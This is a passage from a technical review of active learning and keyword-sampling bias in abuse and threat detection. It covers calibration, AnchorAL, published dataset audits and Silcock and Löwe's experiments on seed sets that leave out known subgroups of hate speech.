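Another method chooses which documents to label based on how the unlabelled pool clusters. Dasgupta and Hsu proposed it in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008), and Dasgupta's survey describes it. Before labelling starts, the builder arranges the pool into a tree of clusters, with the whole pool at the top and single documents at the bottom. The learner then works down the tree.

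1. It treats the whole pool as one cluster, and people label a few random documents from it.
2. If a cluster turns out to be mixed, the learner replaces it with the smaller clusters below it in the tree. The labels collected so far carry over.
3. It spends most of the following labels on clusters that still look mixed, again drawing documents at random within each.
4. When the budget runs out, every document gets the majority label of its cluster. The builder can train an ordinary classifier on the result.

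The learner may choose a cluster, but the documents within it are drawn at random, and the labels don't affect how a cluster splits. The labeled documents are therefore a fair sample of their cluster. Least-confidence selection never provides such a sample. If 59 random documents from a cluster are all harmless, the builder can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the cluster is harmful.

The guarantee depends on the tree. If some set of clusters P in it divides the pool so that at most a share ε of the documents in each differ from the rest in their label, the method finds a labelling with an error of order ε using

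O(|P| × d(P) / ε)

labels, where |P| is the number of clusters and d(P) is the depth of the deepest one. Leaving out the constant factor, 20 clusters at a depth of up to 10 would need about 4,000 labels for an error of 5%.

An error rate of 5% is useless for a rare class, since calling every unmatched message in the example harmless is wrong only 0.6% of the time. The builder would need an error rate of perhaps 0.1%, which requires 200,000 labels according to the formula. The clusters would also have to separate threats from ordinary talk. If the tree groups messages by topic, the threat about the brakes may end up in a cluster of harmless messages about bicycles and get that cluster's majority label.

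Dasgupta tested the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, divided equally among the ten digits, so no class was rare. The method needed about 400 labels on average to reduce the error to 12%. He adds that theorists have not yet clearly established when the method beats random sampling, or by how much.

### What a score of 0.5 means when the class is rare

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Least-confidence selection relies on calibration, at least around 0.5. Calibration fails when the classifier is trained on a balanced set and then scores a pool with few threats.

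Suppose that half of the training set is threats, and that it differs from the unmatched pool only in the proportion of threats. The pool has 164 harmless messages for every threat. A message that scores 0.50 then has only a 0.6% chance of being a threat, while a message with a 50% chance would score 0.994. Least-confidence selection would therefore choose messages for labelling that are almost certainly harmless. Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment began with a balanced seed set and weighted the two classes to offset later imbalance. Only about 10% of the unlabelled documents that the classifier placed in the target class belonged there, compared with 50% to 60% in their news experiment.

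A builder who can roughly estimate how common threats are among unmatched messages can divide the classifier's odds by 164 before selecting messages to label. This should put more threats in each batch, but it moves the selection point from 0.50 to 0.994 on the original scale, while the bicycle threat stays at 0.12. Better calibration therefore helps labelling find more of the threats that the classifier partly recognises, but moves selection further from those it scores low.

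Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, tested the effect of poor calibration on images of digits by randomly rescaling the classifier's raw outputs for each image. Least-confidence selection then chose uninformative images and produced a less accurate classifier than their own method did. That method first asks for labels where the estimated calibration error is largest, and uses the classifier's uncertainty only to break ties. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average calibration error on new data is at most

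ε + √(L² log(2/δ) / (2(m + n))),

where ε is the average error on the labelled items, L is the largest possible error, and m and n are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled items. With a million messages, L equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.05, the second term is about 0.001.

The proof assumes that the estimate of the calibration error is unbiased, and a keyword seed set makes this doubtful. The method estimates the error for an unlabelled message from labelled messages with similar scores. Early on, nearly all the labelled threats contain a trigger word, and a message without one may be much more or less likely to be harmful than a message with one, even if their scores are the same.

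### Overfitting the first boundary

Even a well-calibrated classifier may keep refining the distinction it learned first. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) calls this path dependence. When the harmful class is rare, the early classifier is overconfident that almost everything is harmless, and it is uncertain only about texts similar to the few harmful examples it has seen. Active learning picks each batch from those texts, which makes the boundary around them more precise.

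The AnchorAL method changes the pool every round. It picks ten labelled documents, called anchors, from each class, choosing ones that differ from one another. For each anchor it retrieves the 50 unlabelled documents closest in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. With two classes, this gives at most 1,000 documents, and an ordinary selection rule then chooses the batch from them.

Lesci and Vlachos tested AnchorAL on tasks where each rare class made up at most 1% of the documents. They scored each run by the area under its F1 curve over the rounds, so higher is better but there is no fixed maximum. When the task was to find agricultural products, which made up 0.09% of the collection, anchored pools scored 73.5 on the rare class and random pools of a similar size scored 33.6. On toxic Wikipedia comments at 1% prevalence, with equal numbers of labels, AnchorAL scored 99.0 and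 random pools of 10,000 scored 94.6. An earlier method that retrieves the neighbours of every labelled document scored 97.6 on the same comments. It did slightly better than AnchorAL on business news, perhaps because the missing examples there already lay near the first boundary and exploring elsewhere wasted labels.

It's less clear that anchors would correct a keyword search. *AnchorAL*'s seed sets contained random examples of each rare class, and its scores cover whole classes, so they can't show whether the method found an omitted subgroup. *DEUCE* (2025), which proposes a way to choose documents before any are labelled, observes that remedies for missed clusters often rely on a labelled subset. After a keyword search, every harmful anchor in the first round contains a trigger word, and its neighbours will probably be similar threats.

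The harmless anchors may be more useful here. If one of them is a remark about bicycles, its neighbours could include the threat about the brakes. In a pool of 1,000 messages, a score of 0.12 might be close enough to 0.5 for the message to be selected for labelling, but it would never be close enough in a pool of 990,000.

### Batches full of near-duplicates

Least-confidence selection scores each message separately, so copies of a message all get the same score. If 300 people forward "Home alone tonight, bring soup!", all 300 copies score 0.50 in the worked example, and a batch of 100 might contain nothing else. Labeling all 100 would teach the classifier little more than labeling one. Near-copies cause the same problem, and deleting exact duplicates doesn't remove them.

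Smaller batches help because the classifier retrains before people have labelled the same text many times, but labellers then have to wait more often. Silcock and Löwe avoided this wait for one of their selection rules, discriminative active learning. This rule trains a second model to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones and picks those that least resemble the labelled set. They chose each batch of 100 documents five at a time, retraining the second model after each five as if those documents already had labels. This makes copies of them less likely to enter the rest of the batch.

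Least-confidence selection updates its scores only after people have labeled the messages it picked. To avoid filling a batch with similar messages, a builder can group them and take only one or two from each group, which leaves room for messages whose predicted probability is slightly further from 0.5.

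## What audits of published abuse datasets found

Audits of published datasets give real figures on keyword-matching bias, unlike the invented threats and message counts used so far to explain it. In an audit, researchers work out how others collected a dataset of abusive posts and check what a classifier learns from it. Each dataset is usually named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, so "Waseem" here means the tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016.

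### One classifier on six datasets

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same type of classifier on each of six frequently cited datasets. None of the six is a plain random sample, because abuse is too rare. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. The builders of three datasets drew a random sample and then raised the share of abuse in it, for example by adding posts from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Wiegand and colleagues call this boosted random sampling. The builders of the other three looked for abuse from the start. Those who built the Waseem dataset searched for query words, and those who built the Kumar dataset chose Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse.

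Wiegand and colleagues counted an abusive post as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes. A classifier that labeled every post in the Kaggle dataset harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 47, so scores in the fifties are poor.

| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse | Macro-F1 |
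|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | Targeted | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | Targeted | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | Targeted | 32.7% | 70.4 |

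Classifiers mostly scored lower on datasets with a smaller share of explicit abuse, as one would expect, since swearwords are easy to learn. The exception is Waseem, where the classifier scored 80.5 even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain a word from the lexicon. This mattered because Waseem was by far the most frequently used dataset in the field at the time.

The words that best predicted abuse explain much of this score. In the Founta dataset, they were nearly all swearwords and slurs. In the Waseem dataset, the top ten included "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Many of its tweets discuss whether women should commentate on football, and these words appear almost only in abusive tweets.

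Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier trained on Waseem on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. They read the tweets and judged that at most 5% were abusive. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, its precision was no higher than about 7%. On Waseem itself, its precision averaged over the two classes was 81%.

They also deleted words from Waseem, then retrained and retested the classifier. Without the 17 query words used to collect the data, macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3. Without 25 topic words that predicted abuse but seemed unrelated to it, such as "football", the score fell to 74.7. These words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

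The drop for the query words is notable because Waseem's harmless tweets came from the same search as the abusive ones, so the mere presence of a query word couldn't separate the classes. The specific word still could, since "WomenAgainstFeminism" tended to appear in abusive tweets and "gamergate" in harmless ones. The topic words show that the bias can also extend to words that nobody searched for.

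Deleting informative words would lower almost any classifier's score, and Wiegand and colleagues did not measure the drop from deleting a comparable set of other words. The experiment confirms that the classifier used the deleted words, but some of that use may have been reasonable. The football tweets are stronger evidence of harmful bias because they came from outside the dataset.

The Waseem dataset has another flaw, largely unrelated to vocabulary. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising how three people write. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* (Wich, Eder and colleagues, 2021) found the same skew.

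### Scores on other people's data

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, because two datasets are unlikely to share the same accidental patterns. The table gives the macro-F1 for every combination of training and test datasets. Scores in bold are from the first table, where training and test posts came from the same dataset.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
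|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

Waseem's advantage disappears when classifiers are tested on other datasets. The classifier trained on Waseem averages 58 on the other five, 22 points below its score on Waseem's own data and the largest drop of the six. Classifiers score between 70 and 86 when trained on one boosted random sample and tested on another, but only 53 to 62 when trained on one of the three targeted datasets and tested on another.

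Wiegand and colleagues conclude that targeted sampling and implicit abuse make a dataset more vulnerable to this kind of bias. The pattern is clear, but good transfer between the boosted random samples may partly reflect their shared vocabulary. These samples contain a lot of profanity, and a classifier that has learned swearwords from Wikipedia will find the same ones on Twitter. Kumar also fits the conclusion less well than the other two datasets, since the classifier trained on it scored 69 on Kaggle, almost as much as on Kumar itself.

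Models trained on the Waseem dataset also transferred less well than most of the others when the classifier was BERT, a stronger model than the fairly simple FastText used in these tests. Wich and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on equal-sized samples from five Twitter datasets and tested each model on all five. The models trained on Davidson, Founta and Zampieri transferred better than the one trained on Waseem. Only the model trained on Vidgen, a dataset about COVID-19 and prejudice against East Asians, transferred worse.

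### Searching for slurs and searching for topics

Of the six datasets, the three built by targeted sampling had a larger share of implicit abuse. Explicit abuse made up 33% to 51% of the abuse in those three, compared with 65% to 77% in the boosted random samples. The likely reason is that the builders searched for subjects that attract abuse, and people can be abusive about women in sport or about Muslims without using slurs. Wiegand and colleagues do not establish why the boosted random samples contain so much explicit abuse. It may be the more common kind on social media, or the people who label posts may notice it more easily.

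The kinds of abuse that a keyword search over-represents therefore depend on the keywords. Searching for slurs finds abuse that contains those slurs, while searching for topics finds abuse about those topics, some of it subtle, but misses even crude abuse about other subjects.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, compared three datasets built with different search methods. They sorted posts into abusive (including hate speech), merely offensive, and normal, then checked each post against 1,532 slurs and 298 profanities.

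- Davidson's builders searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase and added posts from the timelines of the users they found.
- Founta's builders began with a random sample and boosted it with posts that had a negative tone and contained terms from word lists.
- AbuseEval is a relabelled version of Zampieri, whose builders mostly searched for phrases that are not offensive in themselves, such as "you are", "she is", "MAGA" and "gun control".

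| | AbuseEval | Founta | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts containing a slur or profanity | 15% | 32% | 99% |
| Abuse containing neither | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) | 22 of 1,430 (1.5%) |
| Normal posts containing a slur or profanity | 583 of 9,460 (6%) | 5,517 of 67,881 (8%) | 3,992 of 4,163 (96%) |
| Strength of the link between keywords and labels | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Davidson's search removed nearly all hate speech without a slur or profanity, so someone who studied only that dataset would conclude that hate speech almost always contains one. The middle column also shows that the share of explicit posts depends heavily on how the class is defined. Founta looks highly explicit in Wiegand and colleagues' table, which combines its offensive and hateful posts, but nearly half of the hateful posts contain no slur or profanity.

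Yin and Zubiaga distinguish keyword-intensive datasets, in which many posts contain keywords, whatever their label, from keyword-dependent datasets, in which the presence of a keyword is a strong clue to the label. They measured dependence with the chi-squared statistic, which grows with the size of the dataset. The last row of the table corrects for size by dividing the statistic by the number of posts and taking the square root, so values range from 0 to 1. Davidson is the most keyword-intensive of the three datasets but the least keyword-dependent, because keywords are also common in its normal posts.

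They then trained BERT on each dataset and looked at its errors.

- On all three, BERT tended to pass abuse that contained no keyword as normal. This was more common than the opposite error of flagging normal posts that contained one.
- False alarms on normal posts with keywords were most common in Founta, where keywords are the strongest clue to the label, and much rarer in Davidson.
- The model trained on Davidson sometimes flagged normal posts without keywords as offensive, which the other two seldom did.

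One would expect the last error if the classifier applies the high odds of abuse in the search results it was trained on to posts without a keyword.

Overall scores hid much of this. If a classifier missed all 22 of Davidson's keyword-free hate posts, its recall on hate speech would fall by only 1.5 percentage points. A test set made from a fifth of the data would contain about four such posts. Tests on other datasets had the same weakness. On Founta, the model trained on Davidson had a macro-F1 of 0.63, and the one trained on AbuseEval had 0.58. Yin and Zubiaga found that AbuseEval was often better training data for posts without keywords, but most of Founta's abusive and offensive posts contain keywords, so the score mostly reflected performance on posts with keywords.

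A lexicon can only roughly identify implicit abuse. Yin and Zubiaga note that people may consider a post explicit if it contains a violent word such as "kill", even though the word is not a slur or a profanity. Some of the 74% in AbuseEval is therefore probably explicit by that standard.

### How much the source of the text matters

The six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared differ in much more than sampling. One comes from Wikipedia, two from Twitter, one from Facebook and two from a mix of sources. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of sampling by applying different sampling methods to the same source. They used the Kaggle posts from Wikipedia and 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. From each they drew samples of 20,000 posts, either at random or by searching for topic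 words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments, they also searched for the single word "Trump". The F1 scores below are for the abusive class only.

| | Abusive | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 64.0% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia, topic words | 6.2% | 65.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments, random | 8.1% | 31.7% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments, topic words | 9.3% | 39.2% | 28.9 |
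| Civil Comments, "Trump" | 13.6% | 39.4% | 38.9 |

Within each source, the broad topic search scored lower than random sampling, by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments, which agrees with Wiegand and colleagues. But the two random samples differ by 32 points, so the source mattered more than the sampling method. The search for "Trump" scored higher than random sampling, perhaps because it returned more abuse to learn from.

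The topic searches also produced slightly more explicit abuse than random sampling, the opposite of the pattern in the six datasets. Razo and Kübler's figures come from a list of 151 words checked by native speakers. The choice of list makes a large difference, since an automatic lexicon with 2,989 entries matched 91% of the abusive posts in the random Wikipedia sample but also 77% of the harmless ones. The connection between topic searches and implicit abuse is therefore less certain than it appears from the six datasets.

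Razo and Kübler's experiment does not show what a topic search causes a classifier to miss, because they trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample. The scores measure how difficult each sample is to classify. To find out what the search causes a classifier to miss, they would have had to train a classifier on posts that matched the search and test it on posts that did not.

### False alarms on harmless trigger words

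People often use trigger words harmlessly. They swear for emphasis, and some groups have reclaimed slurs once aimed at them. A classifier that relies on these words will flag harmless posts, some of which may come from the groups it should protect.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested for this with African American English, a dialect with its own vocabulary and grammar. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including one that Davidson had helped build. They ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language an earlier model associated strongly with either Black or white Americans. The table shows the share of each group's tweets that received each label.

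| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, second version | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

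The only label that went significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was racism in Waseem, which both groups received very rarely.

Keyword search probably contributed to these gaps. The Davidson dataset started with a Twitter search for thousands of Hatebase terms. Some terms common in African American English appear on Twitter much more often than the others, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect, and many were labeled "offensive" or "hate". One variant of the n-word, which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones.

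Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets that contained the same word, to see whether such words explained the whole difference. Among tweets containing that variant of the n-word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the Founta dataset labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, a wider gap than before. The classifiers may therefore have learned to associate other features of the dialect with abuse too.

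Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so the study could measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets in each set, but not how often they were wrong. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between the two sets could explain some of the gap. They consider this unlikely for racism and hate speech, which they expect to be more common in the white-aligned tweets.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Yin and Zubiaga's finding that BERT made relatively few false alarms on keywords within the Davidson dataset. Yin and Zubiaga tested BERT on posts from the same search that supplied its training data, and nearly all of them contained a keyword, while Davidson and colleagues used ordinary tweets and a simpler classifier. Harmless examples from a keyword search can teach a classifier that a slur is not always abuse, but the classifier can still perform poorly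 on tweets that the search would not have returned.

These classifiers are all old by current standards, but the problem persists. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reported that commercial moderation services sometimes flag too much and sometimes too little when they deal with hate speech against groups and variations in language.

### Keyword searches in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still tend to begin with keywords even though they know about these problems. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) describes a fixed list of abusive words as the typical method and criticises it for producing samples with little variety. Its own procedure starts with a small set of seed words for abusive and non-abusive text, then uses numerical representations of meaning to widen the selection.

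For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Ahmed, Nepal and Kautz (2026) searched about 20 billion Reddit posts for discussions related to Make America Healthy Again, a US movement whose themes range from diet to opposition to vaccines. They used keywords on 12 themes and had roughly 1.5 billion matches after cleaning, many of them irrelevant. The word "shot", for example, matched posts about guns as well as vaccines. They therefore trained a classifier to pick out the relevant matches, and it reached an F1 of 0.978 in cross-validation.

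That score is a poor guide to what the project missed. Every post used for training and testing came from the keyword matches, and the classifier then ran only on matches, so more than nine in ten of the original posts never reached it. The test was also fairly easy, because Ahmed and colleagues took their relevant examples from posts that closely resembled a set of model queries, which left out relevant posts with unusual wording. They did make the irrelevant examples harder by replacing easy ones with the 20,000 that were most confusing. A language model later judged whether posts that had passed the classifier were relevant, and its F1 was 0.76 on 1,000 posts that people had labelled. The model and sample were different, but this result suggests that relevance is harder to judge than the classifier's score of 0.978 implies.

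Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss people who express support without using the movement's vocabulary, for example by replying "agreed" or "same here". Their rule of dropping posts of three words or fewer would have removed both replies anyway. They don't report reading a sample of unmatched posts, which could have shown how much relevant discussion the keywords missed.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, used keywords less directly. They studied videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai that could harm teenagers, such as videos that sexualise minors or encourage self-harm. Their classifier used each video's title, speech, on-screen text and images. They built its training data in several steps.

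1. They browsed recommendation feeds without interacting, found some harmful videos, and noted recurring words.
2. They searched for those words, looked through the authors' other videos, and added new words until two rounds in a row produced none.
3. They created accounts that followed and liked these authors, and collected about 10,000 videos that the platforms then recommended.
4. They labelled videos from this collection and selected 1,755 harmful and 1,755 harmless ones.

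The trained classifier ran on whole recommendation feeds, so it could receive harmful videos that contained none of the keywords, which is an advantage over the Reddit project. Its training data could still be narrow. When a search stops producing new words, it has found all the videos connected to its starting points by shared words or authors, but there may be others without those connections. Zhou and colleagues found that 11% of their harmful videos disguised the subject with euphemisms or humour, such as "dimple art" for self-harm. The true share could be higher, because the search may have missed better-disguised videos.

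They tested the classifier twice. On 350 videos kept out of training, it had a recall of 92%. On 1,000 videos from live feeds, recall was 97.95%, which looks like strong evidence that the classifier works outside its training data. But nearly half of those 1,000 videos were harmful, while the classifier flagged only 6.11% of the videos in the main study's feeds. The reported rates fit a sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged videos:

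| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 478 | 22 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 490 | 500 |

If so, the sample contains far too many flagged videos to give the recall for a whole feed. Suppose each half is a random sample of its kind, flagged or passed. In a feed of 100,000 videos, the classifier would flag 6,110, of which about 5,840 would be harmful. It would pass 93,890, of which 2%, or about 1,880, would be harmful. Recall would be about 76%. Because this estimate depends on only ten missed videos, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 1,000 videos, so the correction is tentative. Even so, their check is more informative than one confined to keyword matches, because people looked at videos the classifier had passed.

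### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

The audits all found that classifiers trained on these datasets often miss abuse without familiar words and raise false alarms on harmless text that contains them. It's harder to say how much of this comes from keyword search, because the six datasets differ not only in sampling method but also in platform, topics, authors and definition of abuse. When Razo and Kübler kept the platform fixed, the difference in scores shrank and the difference in explicit abuse reversed.

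Labellers also affect keyword bias. Davidson's labellers were instructed not to judge a tweet by particular words, however offensive. Founta's labellers began with very brief definitions, and Yin and Zubiaga cite a tweet labelled "hateful" that uses the n-word in a reclaimed sense. The strong link between keywords and labels in Founta may therefore be due more to the labelling than to the search.

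An audit also can't measure m, the share of the target class that contains a trigger word, because the datasets' builders never labelled the posts that their search didn't return. The figures of 1.5% and 74% for abuse without keywords apply only to the posts that two different searches returned, not to Twitter as a whole. To isolate the effect of the search, researchers need a collection in which they already know every label. They can then train two classifiers, including the target-class documents without trigger words in only one training set, and test both on the same documents.

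## Experiments in which the missing part of the class is known

In October 2026, Silcock and Löwe experimented on two collections whose labels show which part of the target class each document belongs to. They built seed sets that left out known parts of the class, ran active learning with eight selection rules and with random sampling, and measured how much of the missing part each final classifier could find.

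### Leaving out a known subgroup

The harder of the two tasks uses Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 39,565 social media comments, each rated by several people. The target class is hate speech against a religious group. A comment is in this class if its average hate score is above 1 and every rater agreed that it targets a religion. Hate speech against other kinds of groups is outside the class.

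The training collection has 31,587 comments, of which 424 (1.34%) are in the class. The seed set contains 50 comments from the class, all of them attacking Muslims, and 50 random comments from outside it. It leaves out hate speech against Jews, Christians and five other groups, which makes up 240 of the 424 comments. As a control, Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment with 50 hateful comments drawn at random from the whole class.

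The second task uses AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The class consists of world and sports news, reduced to 1% of the collection, and business and science articles are outside it. The seed set contains world news but no sports news.

Each run started with a seed set of 100 labels and added 100 more in each of ten rounds. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, which Silcock and Löwe retrained from its original weights after every round. They ran every rule once from each of the same 25 seed sets, so differences between the rules come almost entirely from the documents they selected.

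### Why one score is not enough

Recall on omitted subgroups, R_O, is the share of test documents in those subgroups that the final classifier flags. Recall on the represented subgroup, R_R, is defined the same way. Recall on the whole class combines the two, just as it combines recall on matched and unmatched harm.

The hate speech test set has 7,901 comments, of which 47 attack Muslims and 63 attack the omitted groups. A classifier that flagged all 7,901 comments would have an R_O of 100% but an F1 of only 0.03. One that flagged exactly the 47 anti-Muslim comments would have an R_O of zero but an F1 of 0.60, more than three times the best score in the actual experiment. Silcock and Löwe therefore report R_O alongside F1. They also compare R_O with R_R, because a classifier that flags more comments overall will find more of every subgroup. If a rule corrects the bias of the seed set, R_O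 should rise towards R_R.

### How each rule chooses documents

Least-confidence selection picks the documents scored closest to 0.5. Most of the other rules use an embedding, which is a list of numbers that the classifier computes from a document and then uses to score it. Documents that the classifier treats as similar have embeddings close together.

BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, runs the classifier on the same document several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. Silcock and Löwe used ten passes. If p is the probability from one pass, the document's score is

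H(average of p) − average of H(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty. A document that gets 0.1 on five passes and 0.9 on the other five scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. A document that gets 0.5 on all ten scores zero, although least-confidence selection would treat the two alike. A threat that gets 0.02 on every pass also scores zero, so BALD shares the weakness of least-confidence selection for documents that the classifier gets confidently wrong.

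Core-Set selects documents to cover the pool, without using the predicted probabilities. For every unlabelled document, it measures the distance to the nearest document that people have labelled or that is already in the batch. It adds the document with the largest distance, updates the distances, and repeats until the batch is full.

BADGE combines uncertainty with variety. It assumes that the classifier's predicted label is right and computes how training on that label would change the final layer of the network. With two classes, the size of the change is proportional to

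(1 − p_max) × ‖h(x)‖,

where p_max is the probability of the predicted class and h(x) is the embedding. BADGE then picks documents one at a time, with a chance proportional to the squared distance between a document's change and the nearest one already picked. For embeddings of equal length, a document at 0.50 produces a change 25 times as large as one at 0.98. The changes for confidently classified documents all lie close to zero and to each other, so BADGE seldom picks many of them.

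Contrastive active learning (CAL) selects unlabelled documents that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions. For each unlabelled document, it finds the ten nearest labelled documents and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much their predicted probabilities differ from that document's. The documents with the largest average divergence go into the batch. An antisemitic comment that resembles labelled anti-Muslim comments but gets a low score would be a good candidate. CAL will not select an antisemitic comment that resembles only harmless comments and gets the same low score as they do.

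Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) introduced discriminative active learning (DAL) in *Discriminative Active Learning*. DAL picks the documents to which a second model, the discriminator, assigns the highest probability of being unlabelled. In Silcock and Löwe's version, the discriminator takes the classifier's embeddings as input and trains on the labelled documents and a random sample of unlabelled ones until it classifies more than 98% of them correctly. They trained a new discriminator after every five picks to guard against near-duplicates.

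The labels themselves affect DAL only through the embeddings. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz connect the rule to a known bound on how badly a classifier can do on data that differ from its training data. The bound grows with

d = 2 × max |share of unlabelled documents picked out − share of labelled documents picked out|,

where the maximum is over all the discriminators that the network could learn. A keyword filter is one possible discriminator. In the million-message example it picks out 1% of the collection but about half of a seed set made from equal numbers of matched threats and random harmless messages, so d is at least 0.98 out of a possible 2. Adding documents that look unlabelled is a rough, step-by-step way of reducing d.

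When a class is rare, almost every document in the pool is outside it, so DAL may use most of its labels on harmless documents. Silcock and Löwe tested two class-balanced variants meant to prevent this. Version 1 splits the pool into documents the classifier flags and documents it doesn't, then runs DAL on each part to select half of the batch. Version 2 makes the same split, randomly cuts the larger part down to the size of the smaller one, and runs DAL once on both together.

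### What the final classifiers found

The table gives averages over the 25 runs from the biased seed sets. "Omitted" and "represented" are recall on those subgroups.

| Selection rule | Hate speech: omitted | Represented | F1 | AG News: omitted | Represented | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 78% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 68% | 0.73 |
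| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 65% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 63% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 65% | 0.71 |
| CAL | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 62% | 0.70 |
| DAL | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 76% | 0.63 |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 1 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 68% | 0.67 |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 2 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 63% | 0.72 |

On AG News, all eight selection rules recovered the omitted subgroup, and least-confidence selection had the highest F1. Someone who tested active learning only on news topics could reasonably conclude that a biased seed set is harmless.

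On hate speech, DAL found 55% of the omitted subgroups, significantly more than any other rule. It also found slightly more of the represented subgroup than random sampling did. Only DAL and class-balanced DAL version 1 found at least as large a share of the omitted subgroups as of the represented one. Core-Set, CAL and version 2 scored a little below random sampling, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

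F1 was a poor measure of these differences. Class-balanced DAL version 1 had the highest F1, and DAL, BADGE and random sampling were not significantly worse, although BADGE and random sampling found only 10% and 17% of the omitted subgroups. The gap between the two recalls can also mislead. It was only 8 points for least-confidence selection, compared with 32 for random sampling, because the classifier trained with least-confidence selection found very little of either subgroup.

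Precision on hate speech stayed below 0.2 for every rule. DAL's average recall and F1 imply that it flagged roughly 630 test comments to find about 59 of the 110 in the hate speech class. Some of the other flagged comments may have been hate speech against groups the task leaves out, but moderators would still have to read many false alarms.

### What the rules selected

Silcock and Löwe also counted how many documents from the target class each rule chose for labelling. The counts for random sampling are as expected from the make-up of the pool.

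| Chosen in 1,000 labels | Hate speech: from the class | From omitted subgroups | AG News: from the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (expected) | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Least confidence | 69 | 27 | 219 |
| DAL | 101 | 94 | 83 |

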